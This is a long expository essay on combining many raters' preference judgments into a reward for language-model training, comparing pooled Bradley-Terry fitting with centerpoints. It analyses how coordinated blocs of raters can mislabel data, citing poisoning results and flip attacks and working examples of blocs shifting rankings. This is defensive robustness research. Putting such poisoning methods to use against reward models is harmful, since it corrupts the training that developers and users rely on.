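# Centerpoints as a robust aggregate of human preference data, and whether they resist coordinated mislabelling

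## How raters' judgments become a reward, and what a centerpoint is

A centerpoint generalises the median from numbers on a line to points in any dimension. Statisticians and geometers have long studied it as a summary of data that a few outliers cannot move far. It is relevant to training language models because developers use many people's judgments to steer the models, and someone has to decide how to combine those judgments when people disagree or when some of them have agreed in advance to push the model their way.

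### From comparisons to a reward

The reward is built from pairwise comparisons. In each one, a person called a rater reads a prompt and two model answers and picks the better answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

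Developers ask raters to compare answers because, as Lambert observes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Rating forms vary. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, while the public leaderboard LMArena allows ties. Almost everyone then reduces the result to one chosen and one rejected answer, which mostly discards how much better the chosen answer was. Language models can also do the labelling, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

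A reward model, trained on the comparisons, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Developers usually build one by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a small component that outputs the score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains another language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers also use the scores to choose training data and to rank candidate answers before a user sees one. Anyone who alters the scores can therefore affect both how models are trained and which answers users see.

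The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. The formula uses only differences, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and the absolute level of the rewards cannot be determined from the labels. Under this formula, even an honest rater will sometimes pick the answer with the lower reward, so one odd label is poor evidence that anything is wrong.

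### One vector for each rater

In that account, a single reward function serves everybody. Liu and colleagues state the assumption behind it, that all raters share the same preferences and disagree only by chance. Dropping the assumption requires a way to represent each rater's preferences, and the simplest way is linear. Each answer is described by d numbers, its features, and each rater has d weights, one per feature. The rater's reward for an answer is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of each feature times its weight. The list of weights is the rater's preference vector, and it makes the rater a point in d-dimensional space.

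Suppose answers are scored on two features, detail and caution. Answer A has 3 units of detail and 1 of caution; answer B has 1 and 2. Ana, whose weights are (1, 0.5), gives A a reward of 3.5 and B a reward of 2, so she picks A about 82% of the time. Ben, whose weights are (−0.5, 1), gives A a reward of −0.5 and B a reward of 1.5, so he picks A 12% of the time. If Ana's weights were doubled to (2, 1), she would rank every pair of answers the same way but pick A 95% of the time. A rater's ranking therefore depends only on the direction of their preference vector, and a longer vector makes their labels follow that ranking more consistently.

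The features can be a handful of named qualities or the numbers that a language model computes internally for a piece of text. According to Liu and colleagues, there are 768 of these numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. In a linear model, a feature on which the two answers never differ, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out of every comparison, so the labels hold no information about its weight. Developers normally train the whole reward model at once, which changes the features along with the weights, but placing raters in a common space requires features that stay fixed and are the same for everyone.

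Many raters' judgments can be turned into one reward in two ways. Pooling combines all the comparisons, ignoring who gave each label, and fits one function to them, called the pooled reward model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this as the typical pipeline. The per-rater method fits a preference vector to each person's labels and then aggregates the vectors. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study this aggregation step and find it neglected, since the few earlier papers that combine vectors directly mostly take the arithmetic mean. The per-rater method uses more information than pooling, but it requires a record of who gave each label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the available datasets do not reliably include rater identifiers. Each vector is also only an estimate from that rater's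 labels, with its own error.

### From the median to the centerpoint

The arithmetic mean is a bad choice if some raters may be lying. Suppose five raters give the feature "detail" the weights −2, 0, 1, 2 and 10. The mean is 2.2 and the median is 1. If the last rater reports 1,000 instead of 10, the mean rises to 200.2 and the median stays at 1.

Extending the median to more than one dimension takes some care, because points in a plane have no natural order. In *Statistical depth meets computational geometry*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2015) start by ranking numbers from the outside inward. The smallest and largest have depth 1, their inner neighbours have depth 2, and the deepest value is the median. Equivalently, the depth of a location on the line is the number of points at or to its left, or the number at or to its right, whichever is smaller. This definition extends to higher dimensions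 by taking the smallest count over all directions instead of just left and right.

A closed halfspace is everything on one side of a flat cut, including the cut itself. In the plane the cut is a straight line, and in three dimensions it is a plane. Among preference vectors a halfspace has a concrete meaning. The raters who favour answer A over answer B by at least some given margin fill exactly one halfspace, because the margin is an inner product of their weights with the feature difference between A and B. The Tukey depth of a location, named after the statistician John Tukey, is the smallest share of points in any closed halfspace that contains it. In symbols, with θ₁, …, θₙ for the raters' vectors and θ for the location,

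depth(θ) = the minimum, over all directions u, of the share of raters i with u·θᵢ ≥ u·θ

Suppose six raters sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, with the weight each puts on detail on the horizontal axis and the weight on caution on the vertical axis. The depth of a point is the smallest number of raters on either side of any line through it, divided by six. Raters on the line count for both sides. A point outside the hexagon has depth zero, because some line through it has all six raters on one side. A corner has depth 1/6. The center has depth 1/2, because every line through it has at least three raters on each side.

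A centerpoint is any location whose Tukey depth is at least 1/(d+1), and a theorem guarantees that every finite set of points has one. In the plane the threshold is a third, or two of the six raters. Lines joining every second corner of the hexagon form a six-pointed star, and the small hexagon in the middle of the star is the set of centerpoints. A Tukey median is a location of greatest depth, so it is always a centerpoint, because every finite set has a centerpoint. In this example only the exact middle has the greatest depth, so the other centerpoints are not Tukey medians. Where several locations tie for greatest depth, Rousseeuw and Hubert take the centre of gravity of the tied region.

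The threshold, 1/(d+1), falls as the number of features d grows. It is 1/6 with five features and about 1/4,000 with LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features. A point whose guaranteed depth β is below this threshold is an approximate centerpoint.

### Why labels disagree

When two raters label the same pair differently, the right way to aggregate their labels depends on why they disagree.

Some of it is random error, such as slips, fatigue, and answers from people who had no opinion to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect this to decades of survey research in which respondents, asked the same question months apart, gave close to random answers. In their experiments on two datasets, dropping the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The errors leaned in one direction, since pure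 noise around the same average would be unlikely to cause a shift that large. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters the same way at once. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and report no measurement of the effect. If it is right, collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the error.

Raters also disagree because they value different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one user who likes a detailed answer and another who finds it too verbose. Neither has made a mistake. Ana and Ben differ in this way, and retraining them would not and should not make their vectors coincide.

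A rater may also misreport on purpose to get a better outcome for themselves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models each rater as having a true preference vector but labelling according to a different one if the resulting model is better by the true vector. The paper distinguishes this from adversarial corruption, where an attacker alters data without any such aim. Strategic raters are more predictable than attackers, and a designer can try to remove their incentive to misreport. A rule is strategyproof if no single rater can ever gain by misreporting.

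A coordinated bloc is a group of raters who label according to a shared plan instead of their own judgment. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that feedback often comes from ordinary users, and that adversaries among them could bias a reward model towards a demographic group or a political entity. Defences against individual strategic raters may not stop a bloc. For example, the coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median separately for each of the d weights, is strategyproof, but a group can still gain by misreporting together, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

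These causes can't be told apart from the preference vectors alone. A bloc of thirty raters who label as if they shared one vector looks exactly like thirty honest people who do share it. A rule that receives only the vectors must treat the two cases alike, so any limit it puts on the bloc's influence also applies to the honest minority. This seems to be the main drawback of robustness here, and it applies to centerpoints and every other rule of this kind.

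Some manipulation involves no false labels. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) describes a data collector who manipulates the results only by using past judgments to choose which raters see which items. All raters judge truthfully, their workloads stay the same, and each item gets the same number of raters. With hazard ratings of road videos, three raters to a video, this raised one trained model's scores by 3.58 points on a 100-point scale or lowered them by 3.46. A rule aimed at dishonest raters doesn't address this, because every rater is honest.

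### Adding false raters and turning honest ones

How much damage a bloc of false raters can do depends on whether they add to the honest raters or replace some of them. In additive corruption, false raters join and all the honest ones stay, as when someone creates fake accounts on an open platform. In replacement corruption, some honest raters become false, as when someone bribes part of a fixed workforce, so the number of honest raters falls as the number of false ones rises.

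Replacement is a harsher model than addition. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) shows that, for the same corrupted share, replacement lets an adversary do everything addition allows and also delete data. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) treats a version in which the adversary also sees the honest data before choosing what to change.

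To illustrate the difference, suppose nine honest raters have weights of 1 through 9 on a single feature, so the median is 5. Adding four false raters who all report 100 moves the median to 7. If the four lowest honest raters are instead replaced by false raters who report 100, the median moves to 9. Replacement moves the median twice as far because it also removes four honest weights from below the median.

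The breakdown point is the smallest corrupted share that can push an estimate arbitrarily far away. In the example, a bloc must turn five of the nine raters, or add nine new ones, to move the median arbitrarily far. This is a fairly weak form of safety, because with four raters turned, the median stays within the honest range but sits at its edge, on the weight of the most extreme honest rater.

### The question and four positions

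There are several approaches to getting a usable reward from many raters when an unknown group of them may be coordinating their labels. One is to pool all the labels, fit one reward model, and trust the honest majority of the data to outweigh the rest. Another is to fit a vector for each rater and take a centerpoint of those vectors. This has a precedent outside machine learning. In *Multi-Dimensional Social Choice under Frugal Information*, Nehring and Puppe (2024) defend the Tukey median as a rule for collective decisions. Kleine Buening and colleagues also fit a vector for each rater, but use a median that is easier to compute. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University learn a distribution of reward functions instead of choosing a single point. For any two answers, they require the share of functions that score one higher to match the share of raters who prefer it.

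## The case for pooling all raters into one reward model

One good reason to pool all the labels is that a rater usually gives far fewer labels than a reward model has weights. Suppose 1,000 raters label 50 comparisons each, and answers have 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B. Fifty labels cannot determine 4,096 weights, so weights fitted to one rater would mostly reflect assumptions the developer added. Pooling gives 50,000 comparisons for fitting the same number of weights. If raters broadly want the same things, each person's labels improve the estimate for everyone, which statisticians call sharing statistical strength.

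Pooling also averages out independent errors. Ana, in the earlier example, picks answer A over B 82% of the time. If slips reverse one in five of her labels at random, the recorded share falls to 69% (0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 18), which is still above half. Random slips weaken her recorded preference on every pair but don't reverse it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version of this for many raters. With unlimited labels, the fitted model ranks answers by their average reward if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer.

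Pooling also doesn't need rater identifiers, which existing datasets often lack. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard fit doesn't use the number of raters. Pooling needs only one label per comparison, and a second would roughly double the cost of labelling, according to Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. When raters mostly agree, pooling and its alternatives give nearly the same result, so a more elaborate rule adds little.

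### What the pooled fit estimates when raters disagree

The pooled fit gives each answer one reward, whether or not the raters agree. Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward function can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it received, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. If the model predicted too few, raising that answer's reward would make the recorded labels more probable. Predicted wins rise with reward, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this order matches a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average share of wins against all the others.

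Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Among a hundred raters, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. That gives B 140 wins, A 120 and C 40, so B comes first even though 60% of raters rank A first. If C's reward is set at 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model predicts that a rater will pick B over A 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer B.

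This outcome isn't obviously bad, since B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, criticise standard RLHF for compressing disagreement into "a single majoritarian compromise". In this example the result is a compromise, but it isn't what the majority prefers.

Something similar happens with real labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters were told to prefer helpful answers and others were told to prefer harmless ones. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to elicit harmful answers from a language model. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. The rate was 52.4% with only the helpfulness labels and 25.1% with both sets pooled. The pooled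 model's rate fell between the other two because its training data didn't show which instruction each rater had followed.

A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the example, 60 raters in every hundred rank A first. If 21 of them falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's total falls to 119, A's stays at 120, and A comes first. A single such rater would take one win from B and leave B in first place, so the tactic works only for a coordinated bloc. Here the bloc puts the majority's favourite first, but a bloc with a less popular aim can use the same tactic.

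The result also depends on which answers are compared. Without C in the data, A beats B by 60 to 40. If C stays and someone adds three near-copies of A, which split their comparisons with each other evenly, A beats B by 270 wins to 260. No rater changes their mind in either case. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicates can shift the standard fit, and they propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. In their experiment, LLM judges compared answers to a single prompt, and adding duplicates changed the standard fit much more than the reweighted one.

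Dropping the raters' identities also loses information that more data cannot restore. Suppose two raters together pick A over B 60% of the time. Each might pick A 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.4 for A. Or one might almost always pick A, with a lead of 9, while the other picks A 20% of the time, with a lead of −1.4. The pooled labels look the same in both cases, but the average lead in the second is 3.8. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method using only pooled labels can always recover the average reward of two differing raters, however many labels it has.

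### The axioms, and a reply

Social choice theorists judge rules for collective decisions by axioms, properties that a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, by Ge, Halpern and colleagues, applies two axioms to methods for learning reward functions that are linear in the features. Pareto optimality requires the learned function to rank one answer above another whenever every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if some linear reward function can produce such a ranking. Bradley–Terry fitting fails both axioms, as does every other method that minimises a loss from a broad class of convex functions.

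The example with A, B and C already violates the majority axiom, because majorities support the order A, B, C on every pair but the fit returns B, A, C. The Pareto failure is more surprising, since an unrestricted Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference. It happens because a linear reward function cannot score each answer independently. Ge and colleagues construct six answers, three that differ clearly and a near-copy of each. Every rater prefers one particular copy to its original. But the weights that best fit the comparisons between clearly different answers rank that copy below its original, and the difference between the two is so small that it has too little effect on the loss to change the weights. The practical harm in this construction is probably small, because the two answers are almost identical, but the proof rules out any general guarantee that the fit will preserve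 unanimous preferences.

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite these failures. They observe that usually only one person labels each comparison. They prove that if exactly one rater labels each pair, and the reward function can again give each answer any score, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Under the same conditions, it also satisfies Condorcet consistency, which requires an answer that beats every other by majority to come first. With one label per pair, no vote is split, so an answer's total wins equal the number of other answers it beat.

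The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the "majority" on each pair is now the one person who labelled it. Suppose each of the three pairs in the example goes to a different rater chosen at random. The label on A against B favours B 40% of the time, and B then wins both of its comparisons and comes first. A comes first only if both of its labels come from the 60% group, which happens 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. So B is still more likely than A to come first, although most raters prefer A.

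Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's success on these axioms "largely incidental", a by-product of developers saving money on labels. Under their assumption, RLHF still fails Pareto optimality and the axiom that an answer most raters rank first should win. When the data has several labels per pair, they recommend replacing those labels with a single majority label before fitting, which puts A first in the example. This would also help against a bloc, since false labels have no effect on any pair where honest raters outvote them, though a bloc could still tip a close vote. It would not help with only one label per pair, because there are no other labels to outvote a false one.

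### Influence per label and per person

The pooled fit limits how much damage one false label can do. During fitting, each label pulls the weights towards the features of the chosen answer and away from those of the rejected one. The strength of the pull is one minus the probability the model currently gives that label, so it never exceeds 1, even for an absurd label. If v is the difference between the two answers' features, reversing a label changes its pull by exactly v, whatever the current weights are. In this respect the pooled fit is more robust than an average of per-rater vectors, which a single strategic rater can ruin.

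But this limit applies to each label, and one person can give many labels. Suppose 95 honest raters label 20 comparisons each and 5 coordinated raters label 380 each. The coordinated raters are 5% of the people but supply half the labels. A developer could cap the number of labels per person or give prolific raters less weight. Both measures require rater identifiers, which gives up one of the advantages of pooling, and neither stops someone who opens many accounts.

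Equal workloads don't fully solve the problem either. If honest raters rarely see comparisons in which the two answers differ on some feature, a coordinated bloc can supply most of the evidence about that feature's weight while contributing only a small share of the whole dataset.

### Experiments with mislabelled data

Most of the recent experiments on wrong labels use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO still links labels to an implicit reward through the Bradley–Terry formula, so it pools raters in the same way a separate reward model would.

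*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, some with randomly reversed labels. A reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss of quality. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, so random errors did some harm, but the model degraded gradually.

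Real errors are unlikely to be random in this way, since some comparisons are harder than others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the chance of a label being reversed depend on the text, for example on the length of the answers. They measured how often the trained model favoured the right answer in new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.8% with 10% of labels reversed and to 51.9% with 40%. On a dataset with clearer differences between answers, it fell from 98.9% to 93.5% and 58.6% at the same reversal rates. The quality of the generated answers didn't always fall as sharply. On UltraFeedback, the model's win rate against its untrained starting point was 67.0% with clean labels and 64.4% with 40% reversed.

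Much smaller shares can matter when someone targets the changes. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety in reward models, recounts 2024 findings that altering 0.3% to 0.5% of the preference data was enough to steer the trained model. This is consistent with the mild effect of random errors, because a targeted change can affect one particular behaviour and leave the average test score almost unchanged. The experiments with random reversals are therefore of limited use for judging resistance to a bloc, and a good average score is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the labels.

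### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Researchers who want to keep pooling have responded mainly by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The simplest correction applies when every label has the same known probability ε of being reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

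A recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Averaging over the two cases cancels the terms for the wrong label and leaves exactly the loss for the right one. At ε = ½ the labels are pure noise, so the denominator is zero.

When Luo and colleagues gave this method the true error rate, it recovered part of the loss, raising the win rate from 34.5% to 40.0% with 30% of labels reversed. It did worse when errors depended on content. When Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of UltraFeedback labels, its accuracy was 47.7%, below both plain DPO and random guessing.

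Newer methods try to identify wrong labels. Luo and colleagues give each label a weight between 0 and 1. Labels that agree with the current model keep full weight, and labels that strongly contradict it lose weight or even count in reverse. With 30% of labels reversed at random, the method's win rate was 55.1%, better than plain DPO on clean labels, even though it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels. It also flagged 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

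No method can do much better at detecting reversed labels on close comparisons with one label each. If honest and reversed labels were equally common, even a detector that knew the true rewards would misjudge 27% of labels where the two answers' rewards differ by 1, and 5% where they differ by 3, because honest raters pick the lower-reward answer at those rates.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a label is reversed from features of the text. Their method kept 70.8% accuracy on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, while plain DPO fell almost to chance. Its guarantee requires a correct model of which labels get reversed. The experiment made this requirement fairly easy to meet, because the simulated errors came from the same type of model as the one the method fits, although the researchers deliberately gave the method fewer features.

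Correcting labels that contradict a model's predictions can also improve real data. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that reversing the 20% to 25% of human labels that conflicted with a model's predictions led to a better model on two datasets. Some of those labels were surely mistakes. But a rater with unusual values will also give labels that conflict with a model fitted to all raters, so this kind of cleaning can reverse the honest labels of a minority along with careless ones.

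Other methods address errors in the model of preferences rather than in the labels. For example, real preferences can run in cycles, which no single reward function can represent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a second, more flexible preference model to make the estimate less variable. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, judges preferred 77% to 81% of the resulting answers to those of existing methods. The estimate still converges to the same target as the ordinary pooled fit, so if a bloc of raters has moved that target, the method reduces the variance without correcting the error.

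The main weakness of label-by-label methods against a targeted bloc is that they find errors by looking for labels that contradict the current fit. Suppose a bloc wants the reward function to point in a slightly different direction from the honest one. The two directions agree on most comparisons, so the bloc needs false labels only where they disagree. If it can reverse all of those labels, the whole dataset fits the bloc's direction, even though most labels are still correct. Luo and colleagues point out that the initial fit then moves towards the bloc's direction, and their reweighting stays near it. In a milder simulation, where reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preferences, the average error in direction was 0.59 for plain DPO, 0.57 for their method and 0.15 for a fit to the correct labels.

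Reversing every label in the disputed region is an extreme case. If a developer assigns comparisons to raters at random, a small bloc will supply only a small share of the labels on any kind of comparison, and honest labels will usually outnumber false ones. The danger grows when raters choose what to label or when the disputed comparisons are rare. Random assignment is therefore probably a better defence for a pooled model than most changes to the loss, and it doesn't require the developer to know which labels are wrong.

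*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) makes an assumption about how many labels are wrong, but not about which ones. Before training, its method removes the K comparisons whose reversal could change the weights most, without trying to identify false labels. For models that are linear in fixed features, the paper bounds the effect of an attacker reversing any K labels. The bound can be loose if the data contain little information about some direction in feature space, and removing comparisons also discards information from honest labels.

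They tested the method with 30% of labels reversed, which they call a severe stress test. When the reversals fell on the most influential comparisons, removing those comparisons cut the distance from a model trained on clean labels by almost 90%. Against reversals chosen to steer the model towards a particular target, combining removal with a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point worked only 9% better than the penalty alone.

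The guarantee also no longer holds if the attacker reverses more than K labels, so a developer worried about a bloc must guess how many labels its members gave. Knowing the size of the bloc would not be enough with the five raters above, who could have falsified up to 1,900 labels between them.

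## The case for taking a centerpoint of the raters

A centerpoint gives every rater equal weight, whereas the pooled fit gives more weight to raters who label more comparisons. Each rater contributes one preference vector, so the five coordinated raters who supplied half the labels in the earlier example hold only 5% of the vectors. The case for a centerpoint rests on two guarantees. Some minimum share of raters agrees with each preference the aggregate expresses, and a bloc below a certain size cannot push the aggregate outside the range of honest opinion. Both proofs are short and assume that the developer knows each rater's vector exactly.

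### Why every set of raters has a centerpoint

Every set of raters has a location with a depth of at least 1/(d+1). Rado proved this in 1947, before Tukey depth appeared in 1975, according to *Caratheodory's Theorem in Depth* (2015). Mathematicians have since found several other proofs. The survey *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) suggests that the simplest may be the one that uses Helly's theorem.

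A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Helly's theorem applies to any finite collection of at least d+1 convex sets in d-dimensional space. If every d+1 of the sets have a point in common, then a single point lies in all of them. *Voting in agreeable societies* (2008) applies the theorem to voters who each approve of a convex set of platforms. If every d+1 voters all approve of some platform, then there is a platform that every voter approves of.

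The case of four convex sets in the plane shows why this is true. Suppose any three of the sets share a point. For each set, we pick a point that the other three share and give it the number of the set left out. Either the four points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, or one of them lies in the triangle formed by the other three. Suppose the segment from point 1 to point 2 crosses the segment from point 3 to point 4. Points 1 and 2 both belong to sets 3 and 4, so the crossing does too, because the sets are convex. Points 3 and 4 both belong to sets 1 and 2, so the crossing also belongs to those sets, and therefore to all four. The triangle case is similar. *Lecture notes on algebraic methods in combinatorics* (2023) extends the argument to any dimension and any number of sets.

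We can now prove in three steps that a centerpoint exists. Suppose nine raters each have a vector of two weights, so every closed halfspace containing a centerpoint must contain at least three raters. We draw the convex hull of every group of seven or more raters.

1. Any three of these groups have a rater in common, because each leaves out at most two people and three groups together leave out at most six of the nine.
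2. Any three of the hulls therefore share a point, so by Helly's theorem some location θ lies in all of them.
3. If θ were not a centerpoint, some closed halfspace containing it would hold at most two raters. The other seven or more would all lie strictly beyond the cut, and so would their hull. But θ lies in that hull, which is a contradiction.

For n raters and d features, the groups are those with more than dn/(d+1) members. Each group leaves out fewer than n/(d+1) raters, so any d+1 groups together leave out fewer than n and must have at least one rater in common.

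The share 1/(d+1) is also the largest that holds for every population. In the plane, for example, no location has a depth above 1/3 when a third of the raters are at each corner of a triangle. Locations outside the triangle have depth zero. For any location inside it or on its boundary, at least one edge doesn't contain the location. A line through the location parallel to that edge has only the opposite corner, and so only a third of the raters, on the side facing away from the edge. The same argument with d+1 equal groups at the corners of a simplex, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron to d dimensions, gives 1/(d+1).

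Every point in this triangle, including the corners, has a depth of exactly 1/3 and is therefore a centerpoint. A developer who asked only for "a centerpoint" could end up with the exact preferences of one of the three groups. Many populations are more favourable. *Helly's Theorem* (2015) notes that the greatest depth can reach one half, for example when the raters are arranged symmetrically around a point.

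### Support for every verdict

If the aggregate reward is a centerpoint θ and scores answer A above answer B, then at least 1/(d+1) of the raters also prefer A. The raters who prefer A by at least the same margin are those in a closed halfspace that contains θ, and by definition every such halfspace contains at least 1/(d+1) of the raters.

The same reasoning shows that a centerpoint agrees with any preference held by more than d/(d+1) of the raters, however strongly the others disagree. If it didn't, at least 1/(d+1) of the raters would have to be against the preference or indifferent, but fewer than that remain. In particular, a centerpoint never contradicts a unanimous preference, so it is Pareto optimal.

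The pooled fit lacks this property, as Ge and colleagues showed for linear reward functions. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the problem can persist with polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They attribute this to disagreement, which stops the fit from making rewards arbitrarily large, so it favours common comparisons and large differences over rare, close ones. They recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards in an idealised setting where comparisons point in all directions equally often and all the differences have the same length. A centerpoint needs no such condition on the comparisons once the vectors are known.

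Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that unanimity becomes unlikely with many raters. The voters they have in mind are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With a thousand human raters, Pareto optimality would rarely apply, so the more useful part of the guarantee is that a large enough supermajority prevails.

The guarantee is still weak. At d = 9 it ensures only 10% support, so the aggregate may contradict up to 90% of the raters. With 1,000 raters and 4,096 features, 1/(d+1) of the raters is less than one person, so the theorem guarantees only one supporter. A centerpoint can in fact overrule most raters. For example, three equal groups of raters could have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first weight is for detail and the second for caution. The point (1, 0) is then a centerpoint. If answer A has 2 more units of detail than B and 1 less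 of caution, the aggregate at (1, 0) ranks A higher, as does the first group, but the other two groups prefer B. The aggregate therefore overrules two thirds of the raters, while a simple majority vote on this pair would have chosen B.

### Keeping the result inside the honest hull

If a coordinated bloc makes up fewer than n/(d+1) of the n raters, every centerpoint lies in the honest hull, wherever the bloc's members place their vectors and however much they know about everyone else's. If a centerpoint lay outside the honest hull, a hyperplane would separate it from all the honest raters. The closed halfspace on the centerpoint's side would then contain only members of the bloc, and so fewer than n/(d+1) raters. But every closed halfspace that contains a centerpoint must contain at least n/(d+1) raters.

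The limit depends on whether the bloc adds raters or replaces them. If all h honest raters stay and there are d features, there must be fewer than h/d false raters, so with 90 honest raters and two features the limit is 44 fake accounts. If the workforce is fixed at 90 and someone bribes part of it, the limit is 29 bribed raters, and the honest hull is the hull of the 61 or more who remain honest.

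An aggregate in the honest hull is a weighted average of honest vectors, so its margin on any pair lies between the smallest and largest honest margins. The bloc therefore can't make it prefer B when every honest rater prefers A, or make a preference stronger than any honest rater's. But this protects very little if honest raters disagree about every possible pair. The honest hull then surrounds the zero vector and contains vectors pointing in every direction, so the aggregate could have any ranking, and the guarantee limits only how strong its preferences can be.

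Some protection remains in that case, because the support guarantee still applies. At least n/(d+1) raters agree with each of the aggregate's preferences, and at most k of them belong to a bloc of size k, so at least n/(d+1) − k honest raters agree. With 1,000 raters, nine features and a bloc of 40, at least 60 honest raters agree with each preference. That guaranteed number falls to one for a bloc of 99 and to zero at the limit of 100, so a cautious developer would want to stay well below the limit.

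No other rule that uses only the vectors can guarantee a result in the honest hull against a larger bloc. If equal groups again sit at the d+1 corners of a simplex and one group is a bloc, the vectors are the same whichever group it is, so the rule must return the same point in every case. The honest hull is the face opposite the bloc's corner, so the point would have to lie on every face to be in the honest hull in every case. No point lies on every face of a simplex, just as no point lies on all three edges of a triangle, so the result is outside the honest hull for at least one choice of bloc.

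The proof uses the worst-case arrangement, so a larger bloc may still fail. It also doesn't cover rules that use more information, such as verified identities or each rater's past behaviour. Among rules without that information, the centerpoint's worst-case tolerance is the best possible.

### Ninety honest raters and a growing bloc

Take the three groups at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) again, with 30 honest raters in each. The honest hull is the triangle with these groups at its corners. A bloc of fake accounts then joins, all reporting (10, 10).

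| Raters in the bloc | Average of all vectors | Centerpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | the whole triangle |
| 1 | (0.11, 0.11) | only (0.5, 0.5) |
| 9 | (0.91, 0.91) | only (0.5, 0.5) |
| 44 | (3.28, 3.28) | only (0.5, 0.5) |
| 45 | (3.33, 3.33) | the segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (10, 10) |

The average leaves the triangle once the bloc has five members, though a single member would be enough if that member reported larger numbers. The centerpoint stays at (0.5, 0.5), on the edge of the triangle, until the bloc reaches a third of all raters.

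The segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) crosses the segment from (−1, −1) to (10, 10) at (0.5, 0.5). Any halfspace containing that point must contain at least one end of each segment. With 44 attackers, that is at least 60 raters, and a centerpoint requires only 45. Any other location lies in some halfspace that contains at most one cluster. An honest cluster has 30 members, which is too few once the bloc has one member, because the requirement then exceeds 30. The bloc's cluster is too small until it has 45 of 135 raters. At that size, the bloc's own location becomes a centerpoint, and it would remain one if the bloc moved to (1,000, 1,000).

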